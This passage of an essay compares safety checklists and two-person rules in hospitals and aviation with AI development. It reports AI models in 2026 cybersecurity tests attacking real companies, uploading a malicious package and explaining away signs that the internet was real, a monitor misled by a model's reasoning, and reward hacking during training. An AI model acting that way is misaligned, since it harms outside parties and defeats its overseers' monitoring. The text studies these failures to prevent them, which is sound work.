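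Nurses also find ways around the scanner. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, cite research that identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. For example, some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on a cart or scanned drugs for several patients in advance. The computer then records a match even if the nurse goes to the wrong bed. Equipment problems are often the cause. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* lists unusable barcodes, poor system design and interruptions among the obstacles.

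Even a properly used scanner misses some errors. If the doctor prescribed the wrong dose, the computer may confirm it. It also can't measure how much liquid a nurse has drawn into a syringe, and a basic system does not check the settings of an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. Zhao and colleagues describe barcode systems that can complete five of seven checking steps, leaving two for people.

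### When a second check is worth the time

A second nurse is most useful when an error would probably cause serious harm and the second nurse is unlikely to repeat it, as with a miscalculation. If a confusing label causes the error, the hospital should change the label. If a scanner can make the comparison, it will usually be more reliable than a second nurse.

The second nurse also has to know the drug, work out the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer, and feel free to stop a senior colleague. Such a check takes time and a quiet place to work, so a hospital can do only a limited number. ISMP advises against requiring one for every dangerous drug or every child. The trial results suggest choosing an experienced nurse as the second checker, although an inexperienced nurse is more likely to ask for help.

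Setting an infusion pump is a good task for a second nurse to check. In the simulated resuscitations, mistakes in calculating infusion rates or programming the pump accounted for 23 per cent of the clinically severe errors. The second nurse can calculate the rate separately and compare it with the pump's display. There is little reason to have a second nurse confirm that a vitamin tablet is for the right patient, especially if there is a working scanner beside the bed.

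## Checklists and two-person rules in AI development

AI developers already use some checklists and two-person rules to guard against setup errors, but there is little evidence so far about how well they work. These errors can be as small as a misplaced decimal point that gives a patient ten times the intended dose. In 2019, OpenAI published an example in which a misplaced minus sign trained a model to do the opposite of what its developers wanted. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that another setup error had let its models break into real companies' systems during safety tests.

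### A reversed sign

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, taught a language model to write in styles that people preferred, such as a cheerful one. Paid raters compared short passages, and the researchers used their choices to build a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like a passage. They then trained the language model to earn a high score from it. To stop the language model from chasing the score with gibberish, they subtracted a penalty that grew as its writing drifted away from its original style:

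training target = score − penalty

A code change accidentally reversed the sign of the score, so training began to favor the text that people would like least. Such a bug is usually easy to notice, because reversing the sign of the whole formula also rewards the model for drifting from normal English, and the output turns into nonsense. But this bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting, which apparently cancelled the first reversal for that part of the formula and kept the text fluent. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished.

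A second programmer reading the code could easily have missed the error, because a wrong minus sign is hard to spot and the program ran normally. Checking what the program produced would have been more reliable. The model went wrong quickly, so a checklist item such as "read 20 new samples before leaving the run overnight" would probably have caught the error. So would an automatic test that compares a passage raters loved with one they hated and stops the run if the hated passage has the higher training target.

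Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any rater stop the training, an idea modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the assembly line stop production. Like the Michigan rule that let a nurse stop a doctor, this depends on somebody being there to see the error. In some of OpenAI's experiments, raters judged new output throughout the training, but in others the researchers had collected all the ratings beforehand, so no rater would have been there to stop it.

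The raters also have to recognise that something is wrong. In the same project, models trained to summarise articles and online posts learned to copy whole sentences. The raters preferred the copied summaries of online posts to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time, perhaps because copying is an easy way to be accurate and is easy to check. They would probably not have stopped the training over a habit they were rewarding. The researchers did not test the cord, so its value is a matter of judgement.

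### Tests connected to the real internet

Before releasing a model, developers test how good it is at hacking. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Irregular builds such exercises for Anthropic. In several of them, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the open connection.

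| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, and used a password leak from one of the 15 systems that installed it | Kept describing the internet as simulated |
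| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The seven runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and nobody intervened. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test. A first search of 141,006 runs found three of the incidents. It missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, became known in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, according to its September assessment.

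Irregular already had one of the necessary checks. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company normally checks whether a fictional name belongs to a real business. It did this for the scenario in which models attacked a real company, but missed a little-known web address. Irregular now wants to repeat the check before each run, because somebody may register a name after the scenario is written.

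Reading a sample of the transcripts would have been a poor way to find the problem. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong, a reviewer who reads 100 of those runs at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. But the open connection was presumably there in every run with the same faulty setup, so testing the connection once could have revealed it.

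An open connection alone does not explain why the models attacked. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they explained away evidence that the internet was real and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

The researchers reached this view partly by restarting the models from points in the original transcripts and changing the evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when they added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 admitted more readily that it might do harm when they added clearer signs that the internet was real, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

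### The checks Anthropic added

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for the company's own cybersecurity tests and for outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment has no internet access, and someone verifies this before every evaluation. The testers also confirm that the task has a solution, since a model that can't reach its target may look for another target. Before the real test, they ask the model to try to escape the environment, under close supervision and without an internet connection.

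The prompt has to state which systems and actions are allowed. It should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the setup is wrong and the model does have access, the instruction still applies, but the false statement gives the model a reason to treat the real internet as fake.

During the test, a monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the 2026 incidents. This is encouraging, but Anthropic built them after the incidents to catch exactly this kind of failure, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new kind.

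An existing monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards did worse, flagging only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. It had relied on the account it was supposed to check, as a nurse can when they hear a colleague's answer before checking the dose.

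However, hiding the reasoning from a monitor is not always better. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because the model's written reasoning identified the harm. It flagged none of the actions themselves. Using one monitor that reads the reasoning and one that does not would therefore cover more cases than using either alone.

It will take time to learn whether the new rules prevent incidents. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search went wrong, or about one in 23,500. By the rule of three, Anthropic would need about 70,000 runs without an incident to be reasonably sure that the rate had fallen at all. Anthropic tests models at a scale that makes this feasible, whereas airlines would need decades of flights. But runs with the same setup share the same faults, so 70,000 runs of a few exercises would be much weaker evidence than 70,000 runs of many different ones.

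### Mistakes during training

Anthropic has also disclosed mistakes in how it trains models. Much of this training uses environments, which are practice tasks scored automatically. If an environment is flawed, the model can earn the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training of Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty.

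Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic traced the error to several wrong settings in code that had become messy over time.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the system and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Environments must now meet a common specification, and each repaired environment needs a new certificate before it returns to training.

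The review system flagged faulty environments before some of the mistakes got through, but human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. Staff in some English intensive care units similarly dismissed high infection rates as bad data. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A second reviewer might also help if they examined the environment before reading the first reviewer's reasons.

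The review is worth doing because the flaws reviewers look for can have serious consequences, as an experiment at Anthropic shows. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. They then tested it in a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the AI platform Hugging Face. The model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while eight of Anthropic's regular models never did. The flaws were far more concentrated than they would be in ordinary training, and the experiment did not measure how many flaws reviewers catch.

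A review of this kind would not have prevented another decision that Anthropic now regrets. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few environments designed to teach the model to respect limits. The version without them scored slightly worse in safety tests, but within the range of normal variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and later concluded that leaving out the environments had probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. The people who made the choice misjudged weak evidence rather than forgetting a step, so a checklist could at most have required them to explain why they preferred the less cautious version.

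### Two people for access and for code

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so developers protect them from theft. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 standard, a set of safeguards for its more dangerous models, the security measures included two-party authorisation. In such systems, one employee typically requests access and a second has to approve it. This is meant to prevent theft by a dishonest employee or by an outsider who has taken over one employee's account.

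Two-party approval for access to model weights goes back to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, under which the second person watches the work itself. A colleague who approves an access request often sees only the request, so an employee who gives a plausible reason may be able to copy the weights unobserved. Approval is therefore most useful when it covers a specific action for a limited time and the approver knows enough about the work to question the request.

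Thefts of model weights are hopefully too rare to show how much the two-person rule helps. A company could instead stage unjustified access requests and count how many its staff approve, though this would measure the approvers' attention rather than the number of thefts prevented. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures also included limits on how much data can leave its systems. Because model weights are very large files, such limits slow down a thief even after two people have approved access.

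Code review applies the two-person rule to programming. A second programmer, or increasingly an automatic reviewer, reads a change before it takes effect. Anthropic has software that reviews changes to its infrastructure code in this way, but the company does not report how many faults the software finds. A developer could measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting known ones, such as reversed signs and connections left open. The simulation trials with nurses used the same method.

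### Lists for papers, designs and dangerous models

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. Authors state, for example, whether they have discussed the limitations of their work and given enough detail for others to repeat the experiments, and they briefly justify each answer. The checklist is meant to catch omissions in published research rather than prevent laboratory accidents. Because authors report their own answers, testing whether it works would require comparing their papers with similar papers whose authors had not used it.

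*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers borrow design checklists from the aerospace industry. These checklists prompt engineers to think about unusual situations and possible failures while they design a system, so they address mistakes of judgement more than forgotten steps. The paper describes the safety benefits of checklists in aerospace as proven, but the evidence on cockpit checklists does not support so strong a claim.

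Their practical advice is sound, though. They warn that engineers may apply a list blindly, and they recommend avoiding yes-or-no questions and writing items that refer to failures that have really happened. After the 2026 incidents, "Which outside addresses did you try, and what came back?" would be a better question than "Is the environment sealed?" because it is hard to answer without doing the test.

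Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi, in *Boxing AIs*, propose a much broader set of precautions for highly capable models. Gawande's book on checklists was one of their inspirations. Their aim is to keep control of a model even if it is not fully aligned, meaning that it may not reliably want what its developers want. Some of the roughly 30 precautions are two-person rules:

| Precaution | Failure it targets |
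|---|---|
| No one person can get at all the weights or training data | Theft by an insider |
| No one person can release the model | A model that persuades or deceives its guard |
| Two competent people approve risky actions, such as running a lot of code | A harmful action that one reviewer overlooks |
| A supervisor watches the person talking to the model, without seeing the conversation | Manipulation of that person |
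| Separate teams look for dangerous behaviour and correct it | A correction that only hides the behaviour from the test |
| Tests take place in a fully disconnected environment | Escape, or harm to outsiders |
| The model first uses a realistic copy of the internet | Harmful behaviour that appears only online |
| Staff rehearse emergencies, including a shutdown | A slow or failed response |

Most of these are policies rather than checklist items, despite the document's subtitle, *The power of checklists*. "Tests take place in a disconnected environment" becomes a checklist item only when someone has to confirm it before each test. Anthropic already meant its tests to be disconnected in 2026, but it lacked this confirmation step.

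Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi report no measured effects, but the 2026 incidents provide some evidence about two of their ideas. One is to use a supervisor who cannot see the conversation. A monitor's results support this idea, since it caught far more of Mythos 5's actions once it could no longer read the model's reasoning. However, this evidence comes from only one transcript, and a human supervisor may behave differently from a program.

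Having models practice on a copy of the internet as a precaution now looks riskier than it did. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Anthropic suspects that training in simulations may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, more practice on convincing copies could make a model more reckless on the real internet. Developers could check for this by testing the same model before and after such practice.

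Checklists for releasing a model, like any list of known dangers, can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Anthropic tested its models' behaviour before release, but never with a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was a simulation or real. It has now added one. The new test should catch a repeat of the failure, but the next failure may come from another situation that nobody has thought to test.

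*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent experts to verify what developers say about their safety and security. This would help catch checks that are recorded but not done, as many were in the surgical videos. The paper warns that audits could themselves become a "checkbox exercise", and it says an audit's conclusions should lapse when the conditions behind them change. For example, an auditor who found a test environment sealed in March couldn't vouch for it in April if an engineer had since changed the settings.

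### A list to run before a cybersecurity test

The ten steps below are an illustrative checklist for a capture-the-flag test meant to run without internet access. The checklist is not an existing procedure, although several steps come from Anthropic's and Irregular's recommendations. Two people go through it just before the test starts. One reads out each step, and the other carries it out and states the result.

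| Step | Would it have caught the open connection in 2026? |
|---|---|
| 1. From every machine in the test, try to reach several outside addresses, and record what comes back | Yes |
| 2. Developer and evaluator separately write down what the model should be able to reach, then compare | Perhaps, but both might have written "nothing outside" |
| 3. Search again for every invented company name and web address | No, but it might have revealed the real company that Opus 4.7 attacked |
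| 4. Confirm that the target is running and the task has a solution | No, but it could have removed a reason to look elsewhere |
| 5. Read aloud the part of the prompt that names the permitted systems and actions | No, but it would have shown that there was no such part |
| 6. Have the model look for a way out of an identical environment inside a second, sealed one | Probably, if the copy had the same fault |
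| 7. Confirm that the keys for using the model are stored outside the environment | No |
| 8. Stage a harmless forbidden action and confirm that the monitor stops the run | No, but a working monitor could have cut the attacks short |
| 9. Phone the person on call and confirm that they can stop the run | No |
| 10. Set a time within the next day to search the network logs for outside connections | Not before the first run, but soon after it |

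The first step matters most. It has to cover every machine, because the open connection was on machines that the model reached during the exercise, and a check from the starting point alone might have missed it. The person doing it should record the actual response, just as pilots should answer with the flap setting and not with "checked". Better still, a program could try the addresses and block the test if any of them responds. People could then concentrate on the steps that need judgement, such as deciding whether the prompt sets sensible limits.

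Such a list takes little staff time compared with having a second nurse check every dose. If two people spend half an hour on it and the same setup then serves 1,000 runs, it takes less than four seconds of staff time per run. However, Irregular often varies the settings between experiments and usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. Each new setup would need its own check, so the automatic parts would have to be fast enough that nobody is tempted to skip them.

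Checking the logs in step 10 could have made a large difference, even though it comes too late for the first run. The earliest known incident took place in January, and the other three came to light only in July. If someone had searched the January logs the next day and found the outside connections, Anthropic and Irregular could have looked for the same fault in their other exercises.

None of this would have stopped OpenAI's models in July 2026. According to Anthropic's summary, they escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. In step 1, the testers would have found that the environment was sealed, as far as anyone could tell. Step 6 might have revealed the flaw, but only if the model had found it in the rehearsal and reported it.

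The list would also have missed an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. Every item about the setup could have been correct, because the connection was meant to be open.

Clear limits in the prompt may not be enough either. When Anthropic recreated the failure with an exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. These were simulations, and the models may have noticed, so the rates on the real internet could be different. Step 4 is also meant to prevent exercises that can't be solved within the limits. But a model that breaks explicit rules when it gets stuck needs better training and a monitor that can stop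 it, because people complete the checklist before the model starts.

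## When a safety rule survives being copied

AI developers are borrowing checks that worked alongside other safeguards in their original industries. Hospitals have been borrowing from aviation in the same way for about 25 years, and their experience is the best guide to what gets lost when someone copies a rule.

### What hospitals took from airlines

*The Moment of Patient Safety*, a history of patient safety in Britain's National Health Service, describes a surge of interest around 2000, when growing awareness of medical errors led policymakers to look to aviation. The airlines' safety record made them an obvious model. *Aviation and healthcare* (Kapur, Parand and colleagues, 2015) reports that flight hours worldwide rose from about 25 million in 1993 to 54 million in 2013, while deaths fell from about 450 to 250 a year. Deaths per hour flown therefore fell by roughly three-quarters.

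People who knew both fields brought many of aviation's ideas into medicine. David Gaba, who ran simulation training at Stanford's medical school, was also a private pilot. A Dutch surgeon who had flown for the air force founded Wings of Care, an organisation to spread aviation's methods, and co-wrote *Crew resource management in the ICU*.

Crew resource management is training in how a crew communicates, shares out work and questions a superior. *Counterheroism, Common Knowledge, and Ergonomics* (Lewis, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2011) traces it to a 1979 NASA study that attributed most airline disasters to poor communication, leadership and teamwork rather than poor flying or mechanical faults. *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural Transformation* counts six generations of the training since then. In many countries, pilots must now demonstrate the skills every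 year.

Anaesthetists were the first doctors to adopt it. Lewis and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which surgical deaths fell, but the Dutch surgeon and his co-authors concede that there is little evidence about medical errors or patient outcomes. Kapur and colleagues describe a six-day course that hospital staff found helpful, but long-standing habits in their organisations stopped them from changing much when they returned to work.

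Hospitals also copied the sterile cockpit rule, which bans non-essential talk and activity while an aircraft is taxiing or below 10,000 feet. Some nurses now wear brightly coloured vests while giving out drugs to show that they should not be interrupted. The rule is harder to enforce in hospitals because the person interrupting may be a patient who needs help, whereas pilots work behind a locked door and the aircraft passes 10,000 feet at a definite moment.

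### What stayed behind

On an airliner, the checklist is one safeguard among several. Macrae and Stewart (2019) write in *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?* that in many hospitals it may be the only part of a process that anyone has designed with safety in mind. In the invented example of forgotten flaps, removing the automatic warning but keeping the checklist would raise the accident rate from one in 200 million take-offs to one in 200,000.

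Medicine also copied less of aviation's training. Pilots must pass a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator, while doctors in the UK go through revalidation every five years. *Have we gone too far in translating ideas from aviation to patient safety?* (Rogers, 2011) points out that simulators save airlines a great deal of money, because the alternative is to train pilots in an empty aircraft. Hospitals have no such saving to pay for simulators, and medical simulators are less realistic.

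Hospitals adopted incident reporting from aviation, but without much of what made it useful there. Pilots who report their own mistakes are often immune from discipline, except in cases of gross negligence, and a national body investigates every major accident and publishes its findings. England's health service collects more than two million incident reports a year, but Macrae and Stewart write that reporting became almost an end in itself, with too few trained investigators and too much concern about blame. In 2017, England set up a national body to investigate medical incidents.

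A crash usually kills the pilots too, and hospitals could not have copied that personal risk. The risk probably does little to prevent forgetting, since the Northwest pilots at Detroit failed to extend the flaps even though their own lives depended on it. But it may make pilots more willing to accept rules that slow them down.

Airlines can also decide not to fly. A minimum equipment list, sometimes more than 400 pages long, sets out what may be broken on an aircraft and under what conditions it can still take off. If the aircraft, weather or runway does not meet the requirements, the flight does not leave. Surgeons often cannot wait, because a delay may kill the patient. About a fifth of operations start with some equipment missing, so a surgical checklist may reveal a problem that the team has to work around.

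Rogers, an anaesthetist and flying instructor, thinks medicine has copied aviation too readily. He objects that the surgical checklist combines a checklist, which is a quick exchange about facts, with a briefing, which is a discussion of what might go wrong. Pilots keep the two separate. The person reading the surgical list also often answers their own questions, so nobody cross-checks the answers. Macrae and Stewart add that airlines train crews to work together before giving them a checklist, whereas hospitals have hoped the checklist would get staff working as a team.

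Gaba (2011), replying to Rogers, argues that borrowing from aviation has worked well where doctors face similar mental demands to pilots, as in anaesthesia and emergency medicine. Rogers, who works in anaesthesia, calls the comparison with flying dubious. But both could agree that comparing tasks makes more sense than comparing whole industries. Macrae and Stewart describe healthcare as perhaps 20 different industries, and aviation is just as varied. On some twin-engined aircraft, for example, the same engineer is not allowed to do the same maintenance job on both engines, in case they repeat a mistake. A hospital that wants better double checks might learn more from that rule than from anything pilots do.

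### From the pit lane to intensive care

At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, children who have just had heart surgery go from the operating room to intensive care. During the handover, staff have to switch the child to new monitors and pumps, and the surgical team has to brief the intensive care team. Staff often did both at once. Two intensive care doctors and a surgeon, all fans of motor racing, thought the handover resembled a Formula 1 pit stop, in which a team of specialists does a complicated job in a few seconds.

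Catchpole (2012), in *Improving handovers by learning from Scuderia Ferrari*, describes how he and the two doctors took a video of a handover to Ferrari's headquarters in Italy and discussed it with the race technical director. They also consulted two British Airways pilots. The result was a procedure in four stages:

1. About half an hour before the move, intensive care staff receive a form with the settings the child will need, so that they can prepare the bed and equipment.
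2. When the child arrives, each person does an assigned job in connecting the equipment, and nobody starts the verbal handover. The anaesthetist then checks that everything works.
3. The anaesthetist and then the surgeon brief the whole group, while the receiving doctor fills in a form that shows up any gaps.
4. Both teams discuss how they expect the child to recover.

Catchpole, de Leval and colleagues (2007), in *Patient handover from surgery to intensive care*, compared 23 handovers before the change with 27 after it.

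| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average technical errors | 5.42 | 3.15 |
| Average pieces of information left out | 2.09 | 1.07 |
| Average duration | 10.8 minutes | 9.4 minutes |
| Handovers with more than one error of both kinds | 9 of 23 | 3 of 27 |

The fall in technical errors is too large to put down to chance. The other two averages are less certain because their confidence intervals are wide and overlap. This was a before-and-after study at one hospital, the staff could see the observer, and nobody measured whether fewer children came to harm. *Improving Handover of Patients in Critical Care following Cardiac Surgery*, a later audit of the racing model, found better attendance and record-keeping but did not report on patients' health either.

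The most interesting result is that equipment problems and gaps in information were almost unrelated after the change. Before it, handovers with many of one also tended to have many of the other. The link probably weakened because staff no longer had to listen to a briefing while untangling a line.

The hospital adapted a pit crew's rules to suit its own handovers. Catchpole's team first went through the handover step by step, asking how each step could fail and how serious that would be, a method called failure modes and effects analysis. They then looked for ideas that dealt with the biggest risks, let senior staff adapt them, and kept the procedure simple enough to teach in 20 to 30 minutes. Macrae and Stewart recommend a similar approach. Powell-Dunford, Brennan and colleagues (2018), in *Mindful Application of Aviation Practices in Healthcare*, also think that aviation practices are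 more likely to last if hospitals tailor them.

### Six conditions for a useful copy

The cases from aviation and medicine suggest that a copied rule is likely to work under six conditions. These are best treated as reasonable guesses, because they come from looking back at successes and failures and nobody has tested them as a set.

A copied safety rule should address a known failure that keeps happening. Crews had been forgetting to set the flaps since at least 1968, so airlines had many cases from which to learn where the item belonged on the checklist. But deliberate crashes by a pilot left alone in the cockpit are too rare for regulators to tell whether the two-person rule works.

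Someone also has to know the right steps. Pronovost's team could take five steps for central lines from existing guidelines, but Rogers gives an example of a judgement that nobody can write down as a list of steps. Some patients have trouble breathing after an operation because their airway is blocked, but only a few need a breathing tube again. Doctors learn to recognise those few by seeing many such patients.

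A checklist needs a natural moment to pause. The surgical teams in the North American recordings almost always held the time out before the first cut but often skipped the debriefing at the end. Before the cut, the whole team is present and waiting to begin, while at the end people have other work to go to. An organisation can sometimes create a pause, as Great Ormond Street did by postponing the briefing until the equipment was connected.

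Someone has to be able to stop the work. Nurses in Michigan could stop a doctor who skipped a step because hospital managers and the project leaders backed them. The junior doctor in England whose senior allowed only gloves had no such backing. Kapur and colleagues mention a proposal to bring aviation's "two challenge rule" into hospitals, which would let a team member overrule a colleague who had twice failed to respond properly to a challenge.

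Permission to object is not always enough. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned against launching in cold weather, but managers launched anyway. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an organisation has to agree in advance which concerns will stop the work, so that it does not reopen the argument each time.

Staff should soon see whether a safety rule is working. Intensive care units in Michigan, for example, received their infection counts every month. By contrast, a nurse who misses a wrong dose during a double check usually never finds out, because most such errors do no visible harm. The double check can therefore become routine and stop working without anyone noticing.

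Finally, the person who might cause the failure should not be trying to defeat the check. A pilot who has forgotten the flaps would want a colleague to notice, but the Germanwings co-pilot used the door lock, itself a safety measure, to keep the captain out. A rule meant to stop people who intend harm has to be as demanding as the two-person rule for nuclear weapons.

Even a rule that meets most of these conditions can fail, as the childbirth checklist in India did. People need both a reminder to do a step and the means to do it, which is why the Michigan project got hospitals to stock chlorhexidine.

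### The dispute over AI

The main argument against checklists in AI development is that they suit work that people understand well, and AI research is not like that. Kapur and colleagues cite a similar warning that checklists may not fit complex clinical work and that relying on them can weaken other kinds of safety. AI researchers often learn what a model will do only after training it. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on the safety of systems such as flight controls, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that engineers know too little about how a trained model works to verify it as they would an autopilot.

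A copied checklist may also do harm, because a completed form can give managers false confidence. Kroll and colleagues criticise "risk-reduction rituals", such as audits and paperwork that companies adopt without evidence that they improve safety.

A checklist with items that make no sense for a particular experiment can teach staff to break rules. People skip those items to get on with their work, usually nothing happens, and so they skip more. In her study of the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a departure from the standard because it has had no visible consequences so far. Surgical teams that record checks they have not done may have developed the habit in this way. An AI laboratory that changes its methods every few weeks would be at particular risk, because its checklists would soon be out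 of date.

Much of the work at an AI company is routine. Staff repeatedly start training runs, change code, give colleagues access to model weights and set up test environments. They can check whether a test machine can reach the internet without understanding how a model thinks. In one respect, AI developers are in a better position than surgeons, because they can usually postpone a test or a training run and lose mainly time and money, as an airline can when an aircraft is faulty.

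Time pressure can take away that advantage. Kroll and colleagues describe a "permanent rush" as a cause of several disasters, including the loss of the submarine USS Scorpion, whose overhaul the US Navy had cut short to get it back into service. With 48 to 72 hours for a set of tests, Irregular has little time for a check that takes half a day.

### Hazard analysis instead of a list

Specialists in system safety also want AI developers to learn from aviation, but they would start with its methods of analysis rather than single rules. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are bad enough. The system includes the people who run it and the rules they follow. Engineers first list the accidents they want to prevent, then the hazards that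 could lead to them, and then the limits that would keep the system out of those hazardous states.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the development of a critical system into eight steps, from describing its surroundings to making the final case that it is safe. The early steps matter so much, they explain, because failures have come from requirements that missed or underestimated a hazard. In their account, no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. A checklist that only confirmed that the software met its requirements would not have revealed this flaw.

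The AI incidents of 2026 show the difference between the two approaches. A checklist item might read "confirm that the test has no internet connection". The broader hazard is that a model can act on outside computers without permission. Engineers who start from the hazard have to consider every way it could arise, including an open connection, an unknown flaw in the isolation, and access that the testers granted on purpose. The checklist item covers only the open connection. The other two would need a further barrier, such as a monitor that cuts the model off when it attacks an outside system.

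Dobbe also lists four things anyone controlling a system needs: a goal, the power to act, a way to see what is happening and an accurate understanding of how the system works. During Anthropic's tests, the staff had a goal and could have stopped the models, but they had no live view of the attacks and wrongly believed there was no internet connection. A checklist could have corrected that belief, but it could not have let the staff see the attacks as they happened.

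Hazard analysis has its own limits with AI. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a general-purpose model goes into many different products, so its developer can't describe every setting in which it will be used. The companies that build those products would have to do much of the analysis themselves. The method also depends on people's imagination. They can use it to think through how a model might get out, but it can't reveal a flaw that nobody has discovered.

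Kroll and colleagues put even more weight on organisations. They want companies to protect staff who bring bad news and to give critics the power to affect decisions. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, and then changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

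This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for many checklists. That evidence comes mostly from studies of disasters, and companies that never had one may also have rushed their work and ignored critics. Following the advice can also turn into a ritual. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing someone to argue the opposite case had little effect when the others saw the role as a formality. They warn that managers cannot install a safety culture as they would an operating system.

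### Which failures suit a copied rule

Both sides are right about some of the failures that AI companies have already had or are trying to prevent.

| Failure | Most suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A code change reverses the training goal | Automatic test or checklist item | The right result is known and the error shows quickly |
| A test is open to the internet by mistake | Automatic test or checklist item | The same setup step comes up before every test |
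| Reviewers dismiss correct warnings about training tasks | Agreed rules on who may dismiss a warning, and why | The check worked, but people overruled it |
| A company releases the less cautious version of a model | Critics who can delay the release | The evidence is weak and people have to weigh it |
| A model escapes through an unknown flaw | Hazard analysis and a further barrier | Nobody can list the flaw in advance |
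| An employee tries to steal model weights | Two-person rule of the nuclear kind, with limits on data transfer | The thief will try to get round the check |

Defenders of checklists are right about the reversed goal and the open connection, which resemble forgetting to set an aircraft's flaps. Here an AI company can learn from aviation by backing up the human check with an automatic test. The sceptics are right that a completed list could give false reassurance about the release decision and the unknown flaw. System-safety methods are most useful where each part seems to work but the whole fails, as when a review system raises an alarm that the reviewers dismiss.

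*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear technology for lessons about AI. It found that a comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show why a policy would not transfer. AI differs most clearly from the older fields when a check relies on what a model writes, as with the Anthropic monitor that accepted a model's account of a simulation. This can happen even if the model did not intend to deceive anyone. Pilots and nurses sometimes mislead each other, but a person can find out the truth by looking carefully at the flap handle or the syringe, without relying on anyone's explanation. A check on an AI model needs equally independent evidence, such as a record of the network traffic.

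## What a catalogue of mitigations would record

When Anthropic and Irregular discovered in 2026 that supposedly sealed test machines had an open internet connection, airlines had already spent decades dealing with settings that crews forget to check, and hospitals had learned how often staff record checks they have not done. But this useful experience is scattered across accident reports, medical journals and regulators' bulletins, where few AI engineers would think to look.

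A catalogue of mitigations would let someone facing a new hazard look up a failure, such as "a routine setting is wrong and nobody notices", and find out what others had tried and how well it worked. Medicine and aviation have each built something similar for their own use.

### How a health agency grades safety practices

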